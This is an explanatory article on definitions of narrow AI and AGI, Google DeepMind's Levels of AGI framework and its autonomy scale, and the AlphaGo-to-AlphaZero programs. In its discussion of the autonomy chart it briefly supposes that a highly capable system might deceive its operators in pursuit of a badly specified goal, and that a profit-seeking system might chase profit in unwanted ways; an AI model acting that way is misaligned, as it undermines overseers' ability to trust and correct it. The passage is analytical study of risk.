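# From narrow AI to artificial general intelligence: definitions, and whether autonomy and influence grow with generality

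## What narrow AI and general AI mean, and what is claimed about the path between them

Researchers often sort AI systems by the range of tasks they can do. Narrow AI performs one clearly bounded task or a few related ones, such as playing chess, filtering spam or translating road signs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most mental tasks. Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, fall somewhere in between. Many writers picture this range as a continuum, and they often add that more general systems will also act more independently, adapt better to new conditions and have more effect on the world.

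Whether that addition is true depends a good deal on what the words mean, and most of them have more than one meaning.

### Where the terms come from

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI in 2005 as AI that does one particular useful job, of a kind that used to need a human mind, and does it "at human levels or better" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026). "Narrow" therefore describes the range of a system's abilities, not their quality. Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s, played better than nearly everyone alive and was still narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, notes that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its camera.

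Kurzweil also described an early version of the continuum. He expected narrow AI to "continue to become less narrow", covering broader domains and performing more flexibly as engineers refined their methods and combined them into larger designs.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than Kurzweil's book. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to take in general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where someone would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or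 planning a battle.

The AI researchers who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was unhappy with the working title because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). Springer published the book in 2005, a conference series followed, and someone pointed Goertzel to Gubrud's article a few years later. He liked that the new name echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he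 conceded that "general" is an overstatement, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

Legg and Goertzel used the term AGI for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, reviewed nine definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and noted that this one doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Later definitions tend to stipulate an answer. In its primer *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports that the term commonly means matching or exceeding human-level capability on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". For its own purposes METR adopts a more demanding definition, under which the system must do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would,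 "including complex, months-long projects". This definition implies some degree of independence, because a system that needed a person to direct each step would hardly be automating a project of several months.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a Charter in April 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition, and it differs from Legg and Goertzel's in two ways. First, it explicitly makes autonomy part of what AGI is. Second, it measures breadth by economic value. This may leave out abilities with no clear price, as Morris and colleagues observe. It also suggests that someone has to put the system to work before it counts as AGI. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't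 mention autonomy.

The wording has not settled since. Fortune (2026) described several recent attempts to measure general intelligence more rigorously. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued a new statement of principles in 2026. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) summarized the change from the Charter as less about AGI and more about power, though in *Our principles* the company still expects to collaborate with "other AGI efforts".

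Researchers also disagree about what makes a system narrow. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, calls a system narrow if a person has to reprogram or reconfigure it after a small change in the context or the specification. By that test he classed the language models of 2023 as narrow, or "closed-scope", the term he prefers. Their scope was fixed, even though it took in a large share of the tasks that people had written about on the internet, far more than any one person can do. Someone who judges generality by the number of tasks a system can do would put the same models well towards the general end.

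Goertzel also doubts the continuum itself. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building systems with very broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differs qualitatively from building systems with less of both. He reports that AI researchers are far from a consensus on this. If he is right, the gradual broadening Kurzweil describes would stop at some point before reaching general AI.

### Weak and strong AI are about something else

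Narrow and general AI are easy to confuse with an older pair of terms, weak and strong AI. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used these terms for two views of how computers relate to minds. On the weak view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. On the strong view, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

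Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to the symbols he receives, and he identifies them only by shape. If the rules are good enough, his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position as the man, and that running a program can therefore never be enough for understanding.

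Strong AI in Searle's sense does not depend on how wide a range of things a system can do. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned to a crisp and he stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it. That ability is narrow, yet supporters of strong AI held that the machine understood the story. Gubrud's AGI, by contrast, could do nearly any job but need not be conscious.

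Some of the confusion comes from Kurzweil, who used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel avoided "strong AI" because philosophers already used it in Searle's sense, and because its natural antonym is "weak", which he thought described Deep Blue poorly.

### Five properties to keep apart

*Generality* is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a stated standard. *Performance* is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people who have the relevant skill. A pocket calculator performs extremely well but has almost no generality. A chatbot that can help with a cover letter, a recipe and a child's homework has considerable generality, even if it isn't expert at any of them. Any claim about generality depends on the level of performance required, so a system that is general by a beginner's standard may be narrow by a professional's.

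*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system acts without human direction or approval. A robot vacuum that cleans while its owner is out has some autonomy, but a spell-checker that underlines a word and waits for a click has very little.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, found that writers use "autonomy" in two senses. One is the absence of human oversight. The paper places the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 in this group, since under that standard a system is autonomous if it can change its intended use or goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". The other sense is the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. ISO/IEC 22989 also ranks systems by how much they do for themselves, from "no automation", where an operator has full control, to "full automation", where the system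 carries out its entire mission without outside intervention.

Calling a system "autonomous" can mean that it is able to act by itself or that people allow it to. These two senses need separating because a system can have much of one and little of the other. A modern lift makes decisions without anyone's approval, but it operates in a very simple environment, a shaft with some buttons. A programming assistant could be capable of working through a day-long job by itself, but if its user has set it to ask permission before every command, it is allowed to do almost nothing on its own.

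*Adaptability* is the ability to handle new tasks or conditions by learning from experience. A phone keyboard that starts to suggest an unusual surname after its owner has typed it a few times is adapting. There are three things a writer may have in mind here:

1. Learning within a session. A language model that sees a few examples of a format at the start of a conversation can follow the format until the end, although nothing in the model itself has changed.
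2. Lasting learning after release. The keyboard still suggests the surname next month.
3. Speed of acquiring new skills, which means how much practice or instruction a system needs before it becomes competent. A new cashier may master an unfamiliar till in an afternoon.

A system can be good at one of these and very bad at another. For example, a model might learn a new format from two examples but retain nothing after the conversation ends. Learning speed also varies by task. Goertzel expects any real system, however general, to learn some things efficiently and others unacceptably slowly.

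*Environmental influence* is the capacity to change the world outside the system, either directly or through people. A navigation app only shows a route on a screen, but when it shows thousands of drivers the same route, it can fill a quiet street with traffic. Gipiškis and colleagues give larger examples of both kinds of influence. Interactions between several trading algorithms, each working as intended, helped cause the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse of the stock market. Recommendation algorithms on social media act through their users, and may have made societies more polarised just by showing people what they were likely to engage with. In cases like these, the size of the effect depends heavily on what a system is connected to and how many people rely on it.

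Some authors define one of the five in terms of another, which affects any test of whether they rise together. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite of generality, arguing that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance. Gipiškis and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, rank autonomous systems on six levels, and a system must learn during operation to reach the fourth. The definitions themselves therefore guarantee that adaptability comes with generality in the DeepMind definition and with autonomy in the six-level ranking.

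### Three readings of the claim

The claim that autonomy, adaptability and influence grow with generality can mean at least three things, which differ in strength and require different evidence. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

On the *definitional* reading, AGI is autonomous because that is part of what the term means. Anyone who accepts the definition in OpenAI's Charter accepts this for autonomy, and arguably for influence as well, since a system that outperforms people at most paid work would be hard to keep from affecting the world. No experiment can refute this reading. If a system beat human experts in every profession but acted only on their approval, a defender of the Charter could reply that it was not yet "highly autonomous" and so was not AGI. Evidence about usage can count against the reading, for instance evidence that researchers and companies regularly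 apply the term without having autonomy in mind, as OpenAI did in its other wording. The definition also describes only the end point, so even someone who accepts it would need separate evidence that autonomy increases step by step as systems become broader.

The *enabling* reading is that generality makes autonomy possible. In a version of this view held by Morris and colleagues, progress towards AGI "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users choose how much to grant. This is plausible because a system that works unattended will eventually meet a situation that nobody planned for. A narrow system then fails or waits for someone to reconfigure it, whereas a more general one may cope, or may at least recognise that it should ask for help. Similar reasoning applies to adaptability, because a system with broad knowledge has more to draw on when it faces an unfamiliar task,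 and to influence, because it is useful in more places.

A general system kept under close human control is not evidence against the enabling reading, since Morris and colleagues expressly allow that people may build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously. Two other findings would count against it. If narrow systems run for long periods in complicated surroundings without supervision, then generality is not necessary for autonomy, and only a weaker version of the reading remains, in which generality is one route to autonomy among several. If broader systems, left unsupervised, break down as often as the narrower ones before them, then generality does not even help much with autonomy.

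On the *causal* reading, the strongest, generality leads to autonomy because people who have a general system will let it act on its own. Gubrud's 1997 paper contains an early form of this claim. He argued that people, more than materials or technology, had limited industrial production and war, because they tire, make mistakes and go home to rest, and some refuse to take part in senseless wars. Once computers could replace human brains in every role, he expected a fully automated military machine, and he thought rival states would feel pressed to build up first for fear of falling behind. The prediction is that machines will be able to act without oversight and that people will let them, because oversight is slow and expensive.

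On the causal reading, a general system kept under close human control does count as contrary evidence. If companies or armies kept requiring human approval for years, even where a competitor stood to gain by dropping it, that would cast serious doubt on the causal reading. So would a sharp rise in autonomy without a rise in generality, for example because engineers had given an existing model new tools and permissions, since the engineering would then be the cause. For adaptability, the contrary evidence would be a succession of ever broader models that learn nothing lasting after release. For influence, it would be narrow systems that move markets or sway crowds while far broader ones change little.

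A correlation between generality and autonomy would not show that one causes the other. Companies that spend heavily on making their models more general also tend to spend on making them act autonomously, so the two would rise together even without a causal link. Cases in which one changes while the other stays fixed are better evidence.

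## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: a chart of the path and of the autonomy it unlocks

The most detailed version of the enabling reading is Levels of AGI, a framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2023, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised in September 2025. One of its two charts rates AI systems by performance and generality, and the other ranks ways of using them by autonomy. Levels of AGI takes the idea of levels from SAE International, an engineering body whose scale of driving automation gave policymakers and carmakers a shared vocabulary for self-driving cars. The revised version keeps the 2023 ratings of particular systems.

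### Nine definitions of AGI

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing accounts of AGI or something close to it. The accounts differ most in what they treat as essential.

Three of the definitions are based on resemblance to the human mind: Searle's strong AI, Gubrud's definition and Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, now called the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges text with it cannot tell it from a person. Morris and colleagues reject all three as measures. Scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness, and today's language models do well without learning as people do. Those models already pass some versions of the Turing test, which mostly shows how easily people are fooled.

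Legg and Goertzel's cognitive-tasks definition stresses the range of tasks a system can do. So do Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI because they could discuss a huge range of topics in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that this is generality, but reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably doesn't yet perform well enough to count as AGI.

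Murray Shanahan considers learning essential to AGI, which he describes as AI that is not specialised but can learn to do as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Gary Marcus wants flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to ours, and he proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI, but it is much less clear that passing all five would show that it is.

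The last two accounts, OpenAI's Charter and Mustafa Suleyman's "artificial capable intelligence", measure economic results. A system would demonstrate Suleyman's version by turning $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on a long, complicated task in the real world, but they worry that a system aiming only for profit might pursue it in ways nobody wanted.

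Of the nine definitions, only the Charter's explicitly mentions autonomy, though Suleyman's test would be hard to pass without a good deal of it. A system could meet Legg and Goertzel's definition, or Shanahan's, even if a person had to give it each task. In this sample, then, only a minority of definitions make autonomy part of AGI. The idea is old, though. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, notes that the book titled *Artificial General Intelligence* called for "autonomous self-control".

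### Six principles

From this review Morris and colleagues drew six principles for a usable definition:

1. It should describe what a system can do, and leave aside the process by which the system does it.
2. It should cover both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities concern one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
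4. It should depend on potential, not deployment.
5. Its tests should resemble real tasks that people value, a quality researchers call ecological validity.
6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

*Levels of AGI* leaves physical tasks out of its definition partly because most earlier definitions do, and partly because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. The paper acknowledges that a machine may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world, and that physical skill would make a system more general. But it doesn't require physical skill, so a system could reach the top level of its chart without being able to make a bed.

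"Potential, not deployment" matters more for the question of autonomy. Under this principle, a system counts as AGI once someone has demonstrated that it can do the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody puts it to work. "Levels of AGI" doesn't require deployment because deployment depends on law, ethics, safety and public acceptance as well as on technology. If a system had to replace a certain amount of human labour to count as AGI, a government could prevent AGI from existing by banning its use, even if the system had already been built.

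An AGI could therefore be sealed in a laboratory, affect nothing outside it and need permission for every step. "Levels of AGI" defines generality in a way that guarantees neither influence nor autonomy, in the sense of what a system is allowed to do. Whether these rise with generality is an empirical question, which makes the framework useful for testing the claim that they do.

"Levels of AGI" does not fully separate potential from deployment, however. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as an expert system because DALL-E 2 draws better than most people, despite its trouble with fingers and lettering. But the paper adds that the system may be only competent in practice, since most users cannot write the instructions that produce its best work, and some people make money selling such instructions. The paper concludes that tests should approximate deployed performance. This is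 hard to reconcile with the fourth principle, unless "potential" means what a system can do in a trial with ordinary users rather than with its makers.

### The grid of performance and generality

The first chart has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
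|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | None yet |
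| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

(Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", the label in Morris (2024), *Levels of AGI*, the lead author's own summary.)

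From the Competent level upwards, "Levels of AGI" compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers, not that of all adults. A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it performs much better on a few.

AlphaFold combines high performance with low generality. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, so it belongs in the bottom row. But it performs only this task, which puts it in the narrow column, and further improvement at protein folding would not move it to the general column.

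The chatbots of 2023, by contrast, wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but were only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that required getting facts right. The chart therefore classes them as "Emerging AGI". That label is easy to misread, because most people who use the term AGI would not apply it to such a system. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI corresponds best to earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's, Shanahan's and Suleyman's. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and OpenAI's, which sets the threshold at replacing labour, at Exceptional. Two people who agree about what a model can do could therefore disagree about whether it is AGI, because their definitions can be three levels apart.

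### Six levels of autonomy

The second chart describes how people and AI divide the work. For each level of autonomy, Morris and colleagues name the kind of system that unlocks it, meaning one that makes it "possible" or "likely" that people will successfully deploy and adopt this way of working.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Unlocked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | Not applicable |
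| 1: Tool | The human has full control and automates minor sub-tasks | Search engine, grammar checker, sign translation | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising documents, generating code, recommending entertainment | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
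| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program, socialising with an AI character | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads; the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Advancing science with a protein-folding system | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Likely: Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

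("Expert" has a different meaning in each chart. In the grid it is a standard of performance, and here it is a role in which the AI takes the lead.)

Narrow systems can reach high levels of autonomy on this scale. "Levels of AGI" suggests that an exceptional one could lead a piece of scientific work with a human in support, so high autonomy doesn't always require generality. But narrow systems usually need better performance than general ones to unlock the same level. To serve as a consultant, for example, a narrow system should be Expert, while a general one need only be Emerging.

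Morris and colleagues explain this by saying that general systems have uneven abilities. An Emerging AGI may be competent or even expert at some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those. This is sensible, but it attributes the autonomy to skill at the particular task, not to breadth. If a language model codes well enough to work with little help, its ability to write poetry has not obviously contributed to that autonomy.

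Breadth seems to matter more through metacognitive abilities. The authors suspect that the Collaborator, Expert and Agent levels may only work well if a system asks for help at the right times, can model what people think and has some social and emotional skill. They count these abilities as part of generality, so a general system has an advantage at those levels.

The framework has no separate scale for environmental influence, but covers it through the risks it lists at each autonomy level. These range from loss of skill among people who rely on tools to misalignment and concentration of power at the Agent level. Radicalisation and targeted manipulation appear as early as the Consultant level, which includes recommender systems. A system with limited autonomy, such as one that only suggests videos, can evidently have large effects on people.

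### What "unlocked, but not determined" means

Morris and colleagues write that the levels of autonomy "are correlated with" the levels of AGI, meaning that more advanced systems will tend to have more autonomous uses. They also describe autonomy as "unlocked, but not determined by" progress towards AGI. Using a system at a given level of autonomy will probably fail if the system isn't capable enough, but once it is, people can choose whether to give it that autonomy.

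A driving licence works in a similar way. It allows people to drive without obliging them to, so a list of licence holders can't be used to predict who will drive tomorrow. "Levels of AGI" points out that even when a car can drive itself everywhere, people may want to drive by hand to teach a learner, hold a driving test, enjoy themselves, or get home when extreme weather has blinded the sensors. The paper also cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. However, the paper's own scale runs from a human doing everything to a fully autonomous machine, which makes it look as if more automation must mean less human control.

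The car example is also inconsistent with the autonomy chart. Morris and colleagues say a car that can drive itself in all conditions would probably be an exceptional or superhuman *narrow* AI, yet their chart lists only general systems as likely to unlock full autonomy. Perhaps they have in mind an agent that chooses among many kinds of action, whereas a car only drives where its passenger wants to go. In that case the Agent level already includes breadth, so only broad systems can reach it. Otherwise the chart is missing an entry for narrow systems at its highest level.

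### Personal assistants go on sale

The chart's only example at the Agent level was autonomous personal assistants. It listed them as "not yet unlocked" and gave Exceptional AGI as the lowest level likely to unlock them. By 2026 companies were selling personal assistants that could browse the web, send messages and make purchases for their users. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites this definition alongside several others to show that the term has no standard meaning.

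Exceptional AGI would have to match the top one per cent of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Legg, who co-wrote the framework, did not think AI was close to that in September 2026. He said it was too early to declare AGI achieved and still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cited the *Financial Times*. Others in the industry disagreed with him. If he was right, autonomous assistants arrived several levels earlier than the framework's chart had placed them.

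One defence of the chart is that it lists Exceptional AGI only as the level that would make full autonomy likely, without excluding it at lower levels. This is true but doesn't help much, because a policymaker would learn very little from an entry that marked assistants as locked until someone happened to sell them.

A better defence is that the products are not fully autonomous as Morris and colleagues use the term. They explain that their definition of the Agent level implicitly requires an AI that acts "in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight", where aligned means in keeping with what people want, and that knows when to consult people. There is some evidence that agents on the market fell short of this. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what their agents could do and what their own part was. Some misjudged when they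 had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go, a habit the researchers named "prompt gambling". A product whose user must be ready to step in, without knowing when, fits the Expert level better than the Agent level.

A single system may fit more than one level of autonomy. For example, an assistant might wait until its owner asks for a train ticket, compare the options and fill in the forms by itself, then stop for approval before it pays. It is a consultant while it waits, something like an agent while it compares, and an expert with a human supervisor at the end. The scale combines who starts the work, who leads it and how closely anyone supervises it, and a real product can score differently on each.

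The defence also makes the chart harder to test. If an assistant must be reliably aligned to count as fully autonomous, one that misbehaves doesn't count, so no product launch could contradict the chart. Testing the claim would require measuring alignment and help-seeking separately. The chart would then be wrong if, for example, a model that was merely competent at most tasks ran people's affairs for months, consulted them when it should and did nothing they would object to.

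Tying this kind of autonomy to a level of performance raises another difficulty. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and they count alignment and willingness to take risks as tendencies, which their measure of cognitive ability leaves out. A system could pass every test for Exceptional AGI and still have bad tendencies. Morris and colleagues expect the Exceptional and Superhuman levels to unlock full autonomy. They also expect many of the gravest risks at these levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. More ability makes unsupervised work more feasible, but it also makes the consequences worse if the system's aims are wrong.

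On balance, the assistants of 2026 count against the chart as a forecast of what people would build, sell and use, and *Levels of AGI* explains unlocking partly in terms of systems being "deployed and adopted". They are still consistent with the more modest claim that autonomy that needs no supervision requires much better systems than those of 2023. Companies can give a system permission to act before it has the abilities that would justify it. Nothing in the framework rules this out, but the word "unlock" suggests a barrier that does not exist.

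### Two columns and no pass mark

Generality varies continuously, but the grid has only two columns, narrow and general. A program that could do every part of an accountant's job and nothing else would not fit clearly in either. Language models appear in both, as competent narrow AI for short essays and as Emerging AGI overall.

The framework is supposed to chart the path to AGI, but its path runs down the general column, from Emerging to Superhuman, and describes systems that are already broad and become more skilled. It doesn't show how a system gets from narrow to general. Readers can use the grid to compare autonomy in narrow and general systems, but not to follow how autonomy changes as a system broadens.

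Some of the same researchers have since looked for something finer. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, concede that jaggedness "complicates" the notion of generality. They propose to score a model on each task by its distance from the human average, in units of the human standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the model's result, $\mu$ the human average and $\sigma$ the human standard deviation. They cap $z$ at a limit such as ±3 so that one exceptional ability doesn't outweigh the rest. The model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of its capped scores across all tasks.

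In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a hard mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24, which put it 1.99 standard deviations above an expert group. It solved 41 per cent of a set of visual puzzles against a human average of 64.2 per cent, or 1.02 standard deviations below. The index for the two tasks together was 1.50. It fell to 0.91 for the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model had overtaken the average person at the puzzles. The example only illustrates the method, since two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. The index measures evenness, not breadth, so a system equally bad at everything would get a perfect score of zero.

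The grid also lacks a list of tasks and a pass mark. A model that reaches the median of skilled adults on 85 out of 100 tasks is Competent AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but not if the threshold is 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues left this open on purpose because they thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one team and should involve other organisations and disciplines. They also thought no finite list could cover everything a general intelligence might do, so they recommended a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks.

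*Levels of AGI* expects the pass mark to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people also have uneven abilities and we still call them generally intelligent. That is reasonable, but the paper also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. Taken strictly, this would disqualify a system that fails a handful of tasks, even if it met the pass mark.

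A rival definition, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does supply a list, with ten cognitive abilities that each count for ten per cent. DeepMind's own answer came in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues, with Morris and Legg among them, proposed to test systems on ten faculties:

- perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning and memory;
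- reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning;
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of them that the system outperforms on each faculty. This standard differs from the grid's. A system could beat the median adult at programming, which most adults have never learned, and still be well below the median programmer.

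The proposal still sets no pass mark for AGI, but it can rule systems out. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people on any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They think even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures everything people can do.

Burnell and colleagues found good tests for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These gaps are the paper's most important finding for autonomy, because they affect several of the abilities that, according to the Levels of AGI framework, a system needs before anyone can safely leave it to work alone. In early 2026, a developer could fairly easily measure how well a model wrote code, but had much poorer means of checking whether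 it would notice that a task was beyond its abilities and ask for help. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build better tests.

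## Narrow systems with little and with great influence: AlphaZero, driverless cars and a trading program

In the Levels of AGI chart, a narrow system can have considerable autonomy if it performs well enough. Real narrow systems vary widely in autonomy, and even more in how much they can affect the world. DeepMind's game-playing programs reached superhuman strength but acted only on a board or a screen. Waymo's taxis carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. In 2012 a trading program far simpler than either lost its owner more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

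### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory. It has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, so a computer can't examine every continuation. Programmers never found rules of thumb good enough to make up for that.

AlphaGo reduced the search with two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal values called parameters. One network suggested promising moves, and the other estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained them on 30 million moves from experts' games, until they could predict the expert's choice 57 per cent of the time, as Hassabis reported in *AlphaGo* (2016). The program then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The following March it won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, whom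 Hassabis called "the best Go player of the last decade" in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that it also saw only the stones, whereas earlier versions had received some hand-engineered descriptions of the position. They add that it used one network instead of two and no longer played out fast random games to guess who was winning.

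In place of human examples it had self-play, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. Before each move, the program carries out a tree search, which means that it explores a branching set of possible continuations. It follows 1,600 imagined lines of play, and at every position $s$ along a line it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

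$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, $P$ is the probability that the network first assigned to the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant $k$ sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high $P$ early, but the second term shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps returning to a move only if the positions it leads to have good evaluations. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the average for every move that led there.

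The program then chooses its move by the number of visits each one received. During the first 30 moves of a training game, a move with 800 of the 1,600 visits has a one in two chance of being played. After that, the program plays the most visited move.

When the game is over, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

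The first term penalises the network when its forecast $v$ differs from the actual result $z$. The second penalises it when the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ it gives before searching differ from the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network gradually learns to predict immediately what the search found by examining 1,600 lines. The next search starts from these better predictions and finds even better moves.

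AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had first been trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. Human examples were evidently unnecessary at this level, and may have been a handicap. Search remained essential. The larger network's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four.

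AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. In chess, pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did not use these symmetries. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves.

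*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises the program's final evaluation. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program with extensive hand-written chess knowledge, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against the program Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed it towards the most promising moves.

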